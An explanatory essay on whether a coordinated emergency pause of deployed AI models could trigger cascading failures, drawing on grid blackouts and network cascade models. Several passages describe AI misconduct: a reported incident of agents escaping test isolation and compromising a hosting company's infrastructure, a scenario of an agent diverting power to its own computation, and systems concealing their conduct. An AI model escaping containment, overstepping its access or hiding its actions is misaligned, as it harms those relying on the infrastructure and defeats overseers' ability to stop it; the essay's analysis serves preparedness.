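# Could a coordinated emergency pause of widely deployed AI systems trigger cascading failures?

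## What would an emergency pause of AI systems be, and what is a cascading failure?

An emergency pause means stopping or sharply limiting AI systems already in use, at short notice, because they seem dangerous. A coordinated pause covers several AI companies or countries at about the same time. A cascading failure is a sequence in which each failure makes further failures more likely, so the damage grows beyond what the initial event caused. Cascading failures have caused large blackouts, and similar sequences occur in finance, transport and computer networks.

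Hospitals, banks, software firms and public offices now use AI models for part of their work, and many of them use the same few. Switching off a dangerous model would also stop the work done with it. Whether the harm would end there or spread to organisations that never used the model depends largely on how the AI reaches its users and what can replace it.

### How AI reaches a service

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run a copy (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Developers set the weights during training. The stage of training that needs the most computing power takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Running the finished model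 to produce an answer or an action is a separate process called inference. It happens every time somebody uses the model, usually in a data centre far from the user.

Several companies may stand between an AI model and its user. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a customer service chatbot designed by one company and powered by another company's model. If a shop runs such a chatbot, a customer types a question on the shop's website. The shop's software adds its own instructions and sends the text through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The request goes to the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, or to a cloud company that offers the same model on its own machines. Servers there run the model and return its reply. If the provider closes the API, the website still loads and the staff are still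 at work, but the chat window shows an error.

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company database. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machinery, distinguishes the model from the program around it. A model can only request that an email be sent, and the program that holds the email account sends it. An operator can therefore halt an agent by revoking its passwords or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. The halt leaves in place any jobs that the agent has already scheduled and any instructions that it has already sent.

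### Three things that people call a pause

Much confusion comes from the word itself, which people use for three quite different measures.

- **Halting training** keeps developers from making more capable models and leaves existing services as they are. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international capacity to pace the development of automated AI research, a proposal of this type.
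- **Withholding a new model** keeps a finished product off the market while customers go on using the old one. OpenAI did this in June 2026, when it delayed GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government.
- **Stopping models already in use** takes away something on which people have built. Anthropic did so on 12 June 2026, when it withdrew two models from all users within hours of a government order about foreign nationals.

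An emergency pause stops AI models already in use, rather than slowing the development of new ones. Perez makes the same distinction, and observes that proposals to pace development leave open how anyone would stop a system in operation. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) divide possible restrictions by stage: training, inference, and post-training, which is the later adjustment of a trained model. They argue that where dangerous systems already exist, governments would need to concentrate on inference, because limits on training would come too late to matter much. Like an emergency pause, abruptly halting training would remove a large demand for electricity from the grid.

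A pause can be partial. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle them as well as suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A provider might refuse new customers, block one kind of request, or remove an agent's tools but still let it answer questions.

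### Why anyone would want one, and why there is no single plug

The gravest reason for an emergency pause is loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He distinguishes adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to restrain it, from accidental ones, such as when many agents interact faster than people can follow. No incident so far meets the definition. The closest was in July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test escaped their isolation and some 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it.

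Large-scale misuse is another reason for a pause. If attackers are using a model to break into power companies or design a biological weapon, shutting down the model takes the tool away from them. A government or provider might also act on a newly discovered flaw before anyone has exploited it. The US government gave this kind of reason in June 2026, when it cited a demonstrated method of bypassing a model's safeguards. A flaw in a widely used model matters more than a flaw in one application, because every service built on the model may inherit it.

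Strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it. Perez finds that the developer, the company that deploys an agent and the operator of the infrastructure can each stop only part of the system.

| Where the stop falls | Who can make it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre or cloud region | The company that operates it | Copies of the model in other places |
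| Provider's API | The provider | Copies that a cloud company or the provider itself runs separately |
| Application | The company that offers it | Every other application on the same model |
| Agent's accounts and passwords | Whoever administers those accounts | The model, and orders the agent has already sent |
| Downloaded copy of an open-weight model | Whoever holds that copy | All other copies |

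An open-weight model's files are public, so no provider can switch it off everywhere. The difficulty of a shutdown therefore depends heavily on where the AI is running. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, while the system stays inside data centres. They doubt that it is feasible once the system has spread across personal computers, and the measures they list for further research include cutting off parts of the electricity grid.

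An emergency pause does not include those last measures. Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much they would harm society. Class 0 affects at most a single facility. Class 1 restricts data centres, networks or robots more widely, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power and production, with catastrophic collateral damage. A pause of AI services falls into Class 0 or Class 1. Cutting power to a region would do terrible harm even if the region used no AI, so the damage he expects from Class 2 is not evidence about the dangers of pausing AI models.

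### What makes a failure cascade

Suppose a town has three bridges over its river. North Bridge closes for an urgent repair, and its traffic moves to Mill Bridge and South Bridge. Mill Bridge is now so crowded that one broken-down van blocks it, and all the traffic has to use South Bridge. Nurses reach the hospital late, so the night shift cannot go home. This is a cascading failure because the van would not have blocked Mill Bridge without the extra traffic from North Bridge.

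Now suppose that all three bridges use the same make of bolt, an inspector finds that the bolt cracks, and the town closes every bridge on the same morning. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many components fail together because they share a design, a setting or a supplier. One component's failure doesn't have to cause another's.

The less slack there is between the parts of a system, the more tightly coupled they are, and the less time people have to notice a failure and work around it. The town can absorb the loss of North Bridge if its bridges normally run half empty and the hospital plans an hour's overlap between shifts. But if the bridges run nearly full and one shift ends just as the next begins, the same closure quickly disrupts the wards.

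In these terms, a coordinated pause is a deliberate common-mode failure in which the shared component is the model or its provider. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, warns that when several operators share one model, a single upstream compromise can reach many of them at once. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, finds that reliance on a few models and platforms exposes otherwise unconnected sectors to correlated failures. Both works focus on accidents and attacks, but the effects of a deliberate stop would spread through the same dependencies. *SoK* adds that AI can tighten the coupling, since automated decisions shorten the time between events.

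None of this establishes that a cascade would follow. Many services could stop together without causing anything else to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step in a catastrophe scenario does not automatically support the whole pathway. Likewise, an outage shows that customers lost a service, but calling it a cascade also requires evidence that the loss caused further failures.

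### Four routes by which a pause could spread harm

**Lost service.** Organisations that depend on the AI can no longer do the work they used it for, which can disrupt others that depend on them. The June 2026 withdrawal was a small example. It hurt people defending computer networks, according to the think tank CEPA. How soon the loss shows depends largely on the kind of dependence. A service has a run-time dependence if it needs the AI while it operates, as the shop's chatbot does. It has a build-time dependence if people use the AI to write or maintain software that then runs without it. With build-time dependence, the loss takes days or weeks to begin to show, unless the software needs an urgent repair during the pause.

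A pause can overload the providers still running, because customers who lose one model try another. Imagine four providers of equal size, each using 70% of its capacity. If one stops and all its customers move, the other three run at about 93%. If two stop, the other two would face demand equal to 140% of their capacity, and they would slow down or fail even though nobody ordered them to pause. Real customers do not all move, and a provider can turn new ones away, so these figures show only the direction of the effect. They also suggest that pausing half the providers could overload the rest where pausing one would not. If every provider stops, the demand falls on older software, open-weight models and people answering phones.

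**Sudden loss of electricity demand.** Data centres full of AI chips use a lot of power, and an idle chip draws far less than a busy one. Grid operators have to keep generation and consumption in balance from second to second. A sudden drop in consumption raises the grid's frequency and voltage, and if they rise far enough, protective devices disconnect equipment. Sudden disconnections have contributed to blackouts before. A pause could therefore harm people who have no connection with AI, and the risk depends much more on how fast the load falls than on how long the pause lasts.

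Demand surges when service returns, because work piles up during the pause and programs that got no answer often keep resending their requests. Suppose a provider normally uses 80% of its capacity, stops for one hour, and all the missed work waits. When it reopens, only the spare 20% is free for the backlog, so clearing it takes four hours. At 95% of capacity, it takes 19 hours. In general, the clearing time is the length of the pause multiplied by load/(capacity − load). The queue is shorter if some customers give up, but automatic repeat requests lengthen it, sometimes enough to bring the service down again.

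The evidence for these routes is uneven. A pause would cause lost service almost by definition, but how far the effects would spread is an open question. The other three routes are inferred from how networks and power systems behave, and each depends on factors that vary by place, especially spare capacity. One route can also trigger another. For example, a provider that fails under shifted demand causes a new loss of service, and will face its own rush of demand when it comes back.

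### The risk of haste and the risk of delay

Opponents of mandatory shutdown mechanisms emphasize these dangers. In *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), a group of lawyers and technologists argues that a kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about and would create new risks to critical infrastructure. They prefer rigorous testing, security by design, and resilience. Those measures would help in any case, but an operator would still need a plan for when testing has failed and a dangerous system is running.

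On that day, delay also does harm. Perez uses the red stop button on an escalator to illustrate both errors, stopping unnecessarily and failing to stop. An unnecessary abrupt stop can make riders fall. But in February 2026, at a station near Boston, riders passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he later died. Perez also examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Many of those incidents involved deepfakes, fraud or biased scoring, so the figure is a poor guide to how a government would behave in a national emergency. It does show that failure to stop is the usual outcome, so plans need to address it as well as unnecessary stops.

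A cascade can also continue after an AI system is stopped, if the stop comes late. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After the agent is halted, the plants still take days to regain their capacity.

Better information may not arrive in time to settle the matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act on limited evidence may do harm, and those who wait may leave society exposed. If a capable system conceals its conduct, the dilemma could get worse as the stakes rise, because the signs that would justify a stop become harder to find. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats timing as an engineering requirement, under which people must be able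 to detect a problem and intervene faster than the AI can take any safety-relevant action. It also requires that a deployment never create dependencies that prevent an emergency shutdown. If such a dependency has arisen, the operator must remove it before the system continues safety-relevant work.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that as AI becomes embedded in essential services, a critical failure of an advanced model could disrupt many of them. That dependence also makes the model more disruptive to switch off. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who know a shutdown will do only manageable harm are more likely to order it when they should. He offers this as reasoning, without measurements, but it is hard to see why it would be wrong. If it is right, fallbacks for hospitals and payment systems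 both reduce the harm from a pause and make a timely one more likely.

A staged pause proceeds in planned steps by kind of use, which gives a hospital time to switch to its fallback. However, the dangerous model keeps running somewhere in the meantime. That may be acceptable if the model has a flaw that nobody has yet exploited, but much less so if it is already copying itself to other machines.

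## How have disconnections on power grids grown into blackouts?

Engineers know more about cascading failures on power grids than on almost any other network. Recorders on lines and at power stations log events to a fraction of a second, and official panels spend months investigating large blackouts. Three such panels reported on the blackouts of August 2003 in the United States and Canada, November 2006 in continental Europe, and April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. The 2006 blackout most resembles an emergency pause, because it began when a grid company deliberately switched off a working line.

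### What holds a grid together

Grids store little electricity, so generation and demand have to stay in balance. Too much generation raises the grid's frequency, which is the number of cycles the alternating current completes per second, and too little lowers it. The normal frequency is 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. Large deviations can damage turbines. If frequency drops too far, automatic devices disconnect blocks of customers to keep the rest of the grid running. This is called load shedding.

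Voltage also needs balancing, and more locally. It depends on reactive power, the energy that builds up the electric and magnetic fields in and around equipment. Too little reactive power lowers voltage and too much raises it. Generators and special devices in substations can supply or absorb it. Lines absorb it when they carry a lot of power and produce it when they carry little, so voltage tends to rise on a lightly loaded grid.

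Operators can't simply send power down a line of their choice. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains that electricity divides itself among all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance, the alternating-current form of resistance. When a line disconnects, its share moves to the others at once. Suppose three identical lines each carry 600 megawatts (MW) into a city, and each can safely carry 1,000 MW. If one disconnects, the other two carry 900 MW each, which is within their limit. If another disconnects while the city still draws the same power, the last line has to carry 1,800 MW.

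A relay protects equipment by measuring current and voltage at one point and opening a circuit breaker when the readings suggest a problem. This disconnects, or "trips", the line or generator. A short circuit usually causes high current and low voltage, but so does a severe overload of the grid, and the Task Force notes that commonly used relays can't tell the two apart. A relay also trips a line regardless of whether the rest of the grid can do without it. Engineers try to limit the harm by having the relay nearest to a fault act first.

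Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, a safeguard under which the grid must be able to survive the loss of any single line or generator. After such a loss, North American rules in 2003 gave operators at most 30 minutes to make the grid safe against the next one. The rule helps little if several lines fail within that half hour, or if operators don't know that the first one has failed.

### August 2003: an hour without alarms

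The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, in eight US states and Ontario. It started on the northern Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy. The afternoon was warm but not exceptional. At 13:31 a 597 MW generating unit on the shore of Lake Erie tripped, and FirstEnergy had to import more power to replace the lost output. This increased the load on its lines, but they were still well within their limits.

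At 14:14 the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stalled, and there was no alarm to signal this failure. When the main server failed, the stalled program moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. By 15:08 technicians had restarted the main server and believed they had solved the problem, but the alarms still didn't work, and the technicians didn't check with the operators. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the operators went on assuming that a lack of alarms meant the grid was healthy.

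The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinated reliability across the region, had lost much of its own ability to monitor the grid. One of its analysts had turned off automatic runs of a program that estimates the grid's condition so he could fix an error. He fixed it but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. The program wasn't working normally again until 16:04.

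Meanwhile FirstEnergy's main lines were failing.

| Time | Line (345 kilovolts) | Flow as a share of emergency rating | Why it tripped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Touched a tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Touched a tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Touched a tree |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | Above 120% | Relay treated the overload as a short circuit |

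FirstEnergy had let the trees under its lines grow too tall, so three lines failed while carrying less than their emergency rating. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

Other people noticed problems and telephoned FirstEnergy. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, asked about a line that had briefly tripped and reconnected. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. At 15:42 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant called about voltage swings and said, "I don't know how much longer we're going to survive." FirstEnergy's shift supervisor told his manager around 15:45 that they seemed to be losing the system, but the company never declared an emergency.

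The neighbouring operators were also working from outdated information. At 15:35 American Electric Power asked its regional coordinator, PJM, to cut 350 MW of power trades to relieve the Star–South Canton line. Neither knew that the Hanna–Juniper line had tripped three minutes earlier. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, and the Star–South Canton line failed while the operators were discussing why this one was so large. The investigators later calculated that the cut would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers. Only disconnecting some of them would have reduced the flow enough.

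From 15:39, the smaller 138-kilovolt lines began to fail under the extra load from power that the larger lines no longer carried. Sixteen eventually failed, and customers in and around Akron using about 600 MW lost power. The most heavily loaded of these lines tripped at 16:05:55, and the Sammis–Star line tripped two seconds later. Sammis–Star had no short circuit, but its relay measured low voltage and very high current and disconnected the line as it would for a short circuit.

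The Task Force treats that moment as the point after which the wider blackout could no longer be prevented. Its modelling indicates that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have averted it. That is about one-fortieth of the demand eventually lost. The amount needed had been growing quickly as lines failed, so acting earlier would have meant disconnecting less. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, and its operators didn't attempt it by hand because for most of the afternoon they didn't know the grid was in danger.

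Relays then spread the outage beyond Ohio. Many of the lines that tripped over the next five minutes had zone 3 relays, backups that respond to faults well beyond their own line. These relays disconnected their lines in response to overloads, although there was no fault. Each trip moved power onto other lines whose relays did the same. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The Task Force found that companies across the north-east had never tried to coordinate the settings of their line relays, generator protection and load shedding to limit a cascade.

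### November 2006: a line switched off for a ship

In September 2006, the Meyerwerft shipyard in northern Germany asked E.ON Netz, the company that ran that part of the German grid, to switch off a power line over the river Ems at 01:00 on 5 November. The shipyard needed to bring a new cruise ship, the *Norwegian Pearl*, down the river to the North Sea. The 380-kilovolt line had two circuits and ran from Conneforde to Diele. UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, published by the association of continental European grid operators, records that E.ON Netz had switched the line off several times in earlier years.

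Before the line was due to be switched off at 01:00, E.ON Netz calculated that its grid would still meet the N-1 criterion without it. E.ON Netz told two neighbours, RWE TSO in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, which checked their own networks. E.ON Netz and TenneT agreed to reduce the trading capacity between their grids by 350 MW for the hours the line would be off, and TenneT later reduced it by another 159 MW.

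Around noon on 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the switching forward by three hours, to 22:00 on the 4th. E.ON Netz ran a new analysis, found no problem in its own grid and provisionally agreed. It told the neighbouring operators only at 19:00 on the 4th, when the rules no longer allowed a reduction in cross-border trade for that evening. The forecast that E.ON Netz had sent to the other European operators didn't include the new time. TenneT adjusted a transformer to ease the flow on one cross-border line. But the line over the Ems would now be off at a busier hour, without the reduction in trade that had given the original plan a comfortable margin.

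All three companies reassessed the situation around 21:30. RWE TSO calculated that its own grid would be heavily loaded but secure, and TenneT was also satisfied with its own. E.ON Netz staff calculated the present flows but wrongly judged, from experience rather than calculation, that the grid could withstand a further loss after the switching. The two circuits were switched off at 21:38 and 21:39.

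More than 600 MW moved onto a line between Landesbergen, at the E.ON Netz end, and Wehrendorf, at the RWE TSO end. The relay at Landesbergen would trip at 3,000 amperes, but the one at Wehrendorf would trip at 2,100. E.ON Netz's dispatchers didn't know about the lower limit, so they thought the line could carry far more current before tripping than it could. RWE TSO maintained that it had supplied its settings in a regular data exchange, most recently in September 2003. It also mentioned them in one of several phone calls between the control rooms that evening.

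The dispatchers had about half an hour in which they could have changed the output of nearby power stations, as they had done before when lines in that area were heavily loaded, but they saw no immediate need. Shortly after 22:05 the flow rose by another 100 MW and passed RWE TSO's warning level. At 22:08 RWE TSO asked for urgent action. E.ON Netz decided to join two busbars (the conductors that link the lines inside a substation) at Landesbergen, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. In the rush nobody calculated the effect or consulted RWE TSO. The dispatchers joined the busbars at 22:10:11, and the current rose by 67 amperes. The line tripped two seconds later, other lines across the continent followed, and by 22:10:29 the European grid had split into three parts.

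The western part, from Portugal to western Germany, had been importing 8,940 MW from the east and lost it all. Frequency fell to about 49 Hz in eight seconds. Load shedding cut off roughly 17,000 MW of customer demand, nearly twice the missing import, because around 10,900 MW of generation in the area also tripped. Many of those generators were wind turbines and small heat-and-power plants on local networks, where the rules typically required them to stay connected only while frequency was at or above 49.5 Hz.

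The north-east suddenly had too much generation, and its frequency rose to about 51.4 Hz. A sudden loss of demand, such as data centres might cause, would also raise a grid's frequency. Wind turbines in the north-east reconnected automatically while operators were trying to reduce generation, and lines became severely overloaded. The south-east was only about 800 MW short, and its frequency fell slightly.

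More than 15 million households lost power, but the load shedding worked as intended and the western part of the grid didn't collapse. Operators reconnected the three parts within 38 minutes, and supply was back to normal everywhere in under two hours.

An emergency pause could easily begin the same way. Suppose several AI providers agree to switch off a model at a quiet hour, and their customers and competitors prepare for it. A government then sees new evidence and orders the shutdown moved forward to the middle of a working day. Each provider checks that its own systems can cope, and perhaps they can. But nobody has checked whether the remaining providers can handle the extra demand at that hour, or at what point they would start turning customers away.

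One large difference is that the ship could have waited, so E.ON Netz could have refused the new time with little disruption. A government that has just learned that a model is copying itself to other machines could not delay a pause in that way. Preparations for a pause would therefore have to work at any hour of the week, including the hour when a pause would do the most harm.

### April 2025: voltage that rose too fast

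At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026 and summarised it in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). The blackout was the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by too much voltage.

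Voltage in Spain had been unsteady since about 10:30. Two oscillations followed, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Bialek (2026), in a presentation at Cambridge, describes the first, from 12:03 to 12:08, as local to the peninsula and attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant. The second began at 12:19 and lasted about two minutes. Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, points out that it matched a well-known pattern in which the eastern and western ends of the continental grid swing against each other. The same pattern appeared again on 1 May with no reported loss of generators, so the oscillation alone evidently wasn't enough to cause a blackout.

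The French and Spanish operators responded with measures from their common protocol, and the oscillations died down. But the measures reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within the permitted range. Low voltage during the oscillations had also forced the Spanish operators to disconnect some of their shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power and hold voltage down. When voltage began to climb quickly at 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The operators had to switch the reactors by hand and couldn't connect the rest soon enough.

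Spain's grid also had little margin for a rise in voltage. Its rules allowed the 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, against 420 in Portugal, and generators would start to disconnect not far above that. Many solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations did less to control voltage than the rules required.

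A generator that absorbs reactive power keeps voltage down. If high voltage causes it to trip, the absorption stops, voltage rises further, and the next generator reaches its limit. ENTSO-E gives this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation tripped in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW tripped in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW tripped across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe |
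| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

The three losses of generation totalled about 2,000 MW in 20 seconds. Load shedding began automatically in Spain and Portugal as frequency fell, but it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power too, so disconnecting customers removes more of what was holding the voltage down. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication for grid engineers, the blackout was complete at 12:33:29. Spain had lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore supply, while Portugal had lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

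Digital Substation counts at least ten relay trips that broke the applicable requirements, including some that disconnected units instantly because of a voltage measured away from the plant's grid connection point. Many small solar installations, each under 1 MW, also disconnected, and the companies that ran the local networks could not monitor them in real time. Yet by the operators' own calculations, the grid had met the N-1 criterion all morning.

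### The slow phase and the fast phase

All three blackouts had a long stretch in which things got worse gradually, then a very short one in which they fell apart.

| Blackout | Slow phase | Fast phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 60 minutes, from the first lasting loss of a main FirstEnergy line to the loss of Sammis–Star | About 7 minutes, until the cascade had run its course |
| 2006 | 31 minutes, from the switching-off to the trip at Wehrendorf | About 15 seconds, until the grid had split |
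| 2025 | 30 minutes, from the first oscillation to the trip in Granada | 32 seconds, until the blackout was complete |

The slow phase is much longer than the fast phase, wherever one starts the clock. People make the decisions in the slow phase, but relays control the fast phase almost entirely automatically. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force states that nobody can stop a cascade by hand once it has started.

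It is fair to say that the operators wasted the slow phase in 2003 and 2006, when disconnecting some customers or changing the output of power stations would probably have been enough. This is less clear for 2025. Enlit World, another trade publication, reports the panel's finding that substantial reactor capacity was available and went unused as voltage rose. But the voltage was within limits until shortly before the end, and the operators had good reason to disconnect reactors because of the oscillations. They may have had only a minute or two in which the right action was both obvious and possible.

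For an AI pause, this suggests that any step needing human judgement, such as deciding which hospitals keep access, should come before the order or very early in it. If demand then starts to knock out one provider after another, only limits that providers have already built into their systems will act in time.

### Reasonable actions that add up badly

Few people in these accounts did anything that looked foolish given what they knew. The harm came from the effects of each action on other operators' parts of the grid. RWE TSO had calculated that its grid was secure, and its relay protected its line at the current it was set for. The Spanish and French operators followed their protocol. The relays also prevented a good deal of damage. UCTE notes that the fast separation in 2006 spared equipment from destructive mechanical forces.

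Settings caused trouble both when they differed and when they matched. The two ends of the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line had different settings, and one company didn't know the other's. The small generators in western Europe had much the same setting, and a great many of them disconnected together. Making all settings uniform would have fixed the first problem but worsened the second. AI services could have a similar weakness if thousands of companies program their software to switch to the same backup provider after the same number of errors. Each company's choice would be sensible on its own, but the backup provider would receive all their traffic within seconds.

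Disconnecting parts of a grid can also stop a cascade. Load shedding did this in western Europe in 2006, and the lack of it was decisive in Ohio. In Spain it was the wrong remedy for the fault. A planned disconnection seems to help when it removes the actual strain, comes early enough, and leaves the remaining parts able to support themselves. An emergency pause would not automatically meet any of these conditions, because it is meant to stop a dangerous model rather than to relieve an overloaded network.

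### Why the investigators name several causes

The Task Force sorts the causes of the 2003 blackout into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' lack of awareness that afternoon, its failure to trim trees, and weak support from the regional coordinators. It blames the companies' failure to manage reactive power rather than the shortage itself. UCTE names two main causes, the breach of the N-1 criterion and poor coordination between companies, along with several factors that made matters worse.

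The 2025 blackout quickly became a political argument. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that it raised doubts about Spain's reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close its nuclear plants, but that the government and some experts rejected the connection. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators. The association's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). His correction is useful, but one of the gaps in voltage control was the way many solar and wind plants operated.

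E.ON Netz had switched off the line over the Ems several times without incident before doing so contributed to a continental emergency in 2006. The outcome was different that evening because of how heavily the neighbouring lines were loaded and what the dispatchers knew about them. A smooth pause of AI systems on a quiet weekend would therefore be weak evidence that a pause would go smoothly on a busy weekday, when other providers may have no spare capacity.

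## When do network models predict a cascade, and do they fit AI services?

Blackouts leave detailed records, but there is no comparable record of a coordinated pause of AI systems. Researchers study cascades in general using simplified networks of linked nodes, with a rule that determines when a node fails. A node might represent a substation, a bank or an AI provider. These models omit nearly everything about real organisations and are useful mainly for finding the conditions under which a small failure grows into a large one.

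### How far a chain of failures runs

The simplest model ignores the shape of the network and only counts failures. In a branching process, each failure causes a random number of further failures, m on average. If n components fail at the start, they cause about nm more, those cause about nm², and so on. When m is below 1, the average total is

n + nm + nm² + … = n/(1 − m)

*A branching process approximation to cascading load-dependent system failure* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) applies this result to power grids. Suppose 20 services stop and m is 0.8. They bring down about 16 others, which bring down about 13 more, and the chain ends after about 100 services have stopped in total. If m were 0.5, the total would be about 40. When m is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the last, and failures can spread until few services are left to fail.

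*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) tests the model on 8,864 automatic line outages that one North American utility recorded over ten years. It groups these into 5,227 cascades by their timing. The 6,254 outages that began cascades led to 1,143 in the next stage, so m was 0.18. It rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in the following stages and levelled off at about 0.75. A branching process with these values closely matched the actual distribution of cascade sizes. The calculations also suggest that reducing m at an early stage prevents more large cascades than the same reduction later.

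Part of the rise in m could be a selection effect, since cascades that begin on a stormy or heavily loaded day are more likely to reach the later stages. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) reports a similar test on a smaller grid and cautions that the model, although it reproduces the number of failures in a cascade, doesn't identify which failure caused which.

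A coordinated pause differs from an ordinary outage mainly in the size of n. If a pause stops 10,000 services at once and m is only 0.2, a total of 12,500 services fail. The knock-on failures don't come close to sustaining themselves, but the damage is still wide because the pause directly stops four-fifths of those services. Preventing every knock-on failure would save 2,500 services, but the other 10,000 would still need a fallback.

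The formula may understate the harm from a large pause. It assumes that failures spread independently, which is reasonable when a few components fail in a big system. If thousands of services stop together and turn to the same substitute, m is likely to rise. But Dobson, Wierzbicki and colleagues (2006), in *An estimator of propagation of cascading failure*, note that many real cascades stop well short of the whole grid, perhaps because load shedding relieves the strain or because part of the grid separates successfully.

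### When a failed node's work moves elsewhere

A branching process takes m as given. To see where it comes from, one needs a mechanism by which one failure leads to another, and overload is the most familiar. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, model it as follows:

1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest route between them. A node's load, L, is the number of these routes that pass through it.
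2. Each node has a capacity of (1 + a)L, where a is its spare capacity. If a is 0.25, every node can carry a quarter more than its normal load.
3. One node fails, and traffic that passed through it takes the next shortest route.
4. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails permanently. The traffic moves again, and the process repeats until no node is overloaded.

Motter and Lai found that large cascades occur only when loads are very uneven and the first node to fail is among the most heavily loaded. In networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few large hubs and 20% spare capacity, the loss of one hub shut down or cut off more than 3,000 other nodes. The loss of a random node usually did little. When every node had exactly three links, there was no cascade even with only 5% spare capacity.

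The AI industry looks much more like the network with hubs. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to record ties among about 9,700 organisations. Among companies, the best-connected 10% accounted for about 80% of the ties. These ties measure relationships rather than traffic, so they are only a rough guide to load. But pausing the largest providers would remove hubs, which is the worst kind of trigger in Motter and Lai's model.

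A pause could also remove several providers at once. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) applies the same model to large initial losses and finds that most of the network survives unless the loss exceeds a threshold, beyond which the network disintegrates. If AI services behaved at all like this, pausing one more provider could do far more harm than pausing the one before.

A short formula extends the earlier example of four equal providers to providers of any size. Suppose a paused provider has a share s of all demand, and every provider has spare capacity a relative to its present load. The others carry 1 − s and have room for a(1 − s) more. They can therefore absorb this fraction of the paused provider's demand:

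a(1 − s)/s

With s = 0.4 and a = 0.25, the fraction is 37.5%. Out of 100 units of demand, the pause displaces 40, the other providers have room for 15, and 25 go unserved. The formula also works when several providers pause together, with s as their combined share.

| Share of demand paused | Part of it that the others can absorb | Load on the others if every customer switches | Share of all demand that no provider can serve |
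|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% of capacity | 0% |
| 40% | 37.5% | 133% | 25% |
| 60% | 16.7% | 200% | 50% |
| 80% | 6.3% | 400% | 75% |
| 100% | None | No provider is left | 100% |

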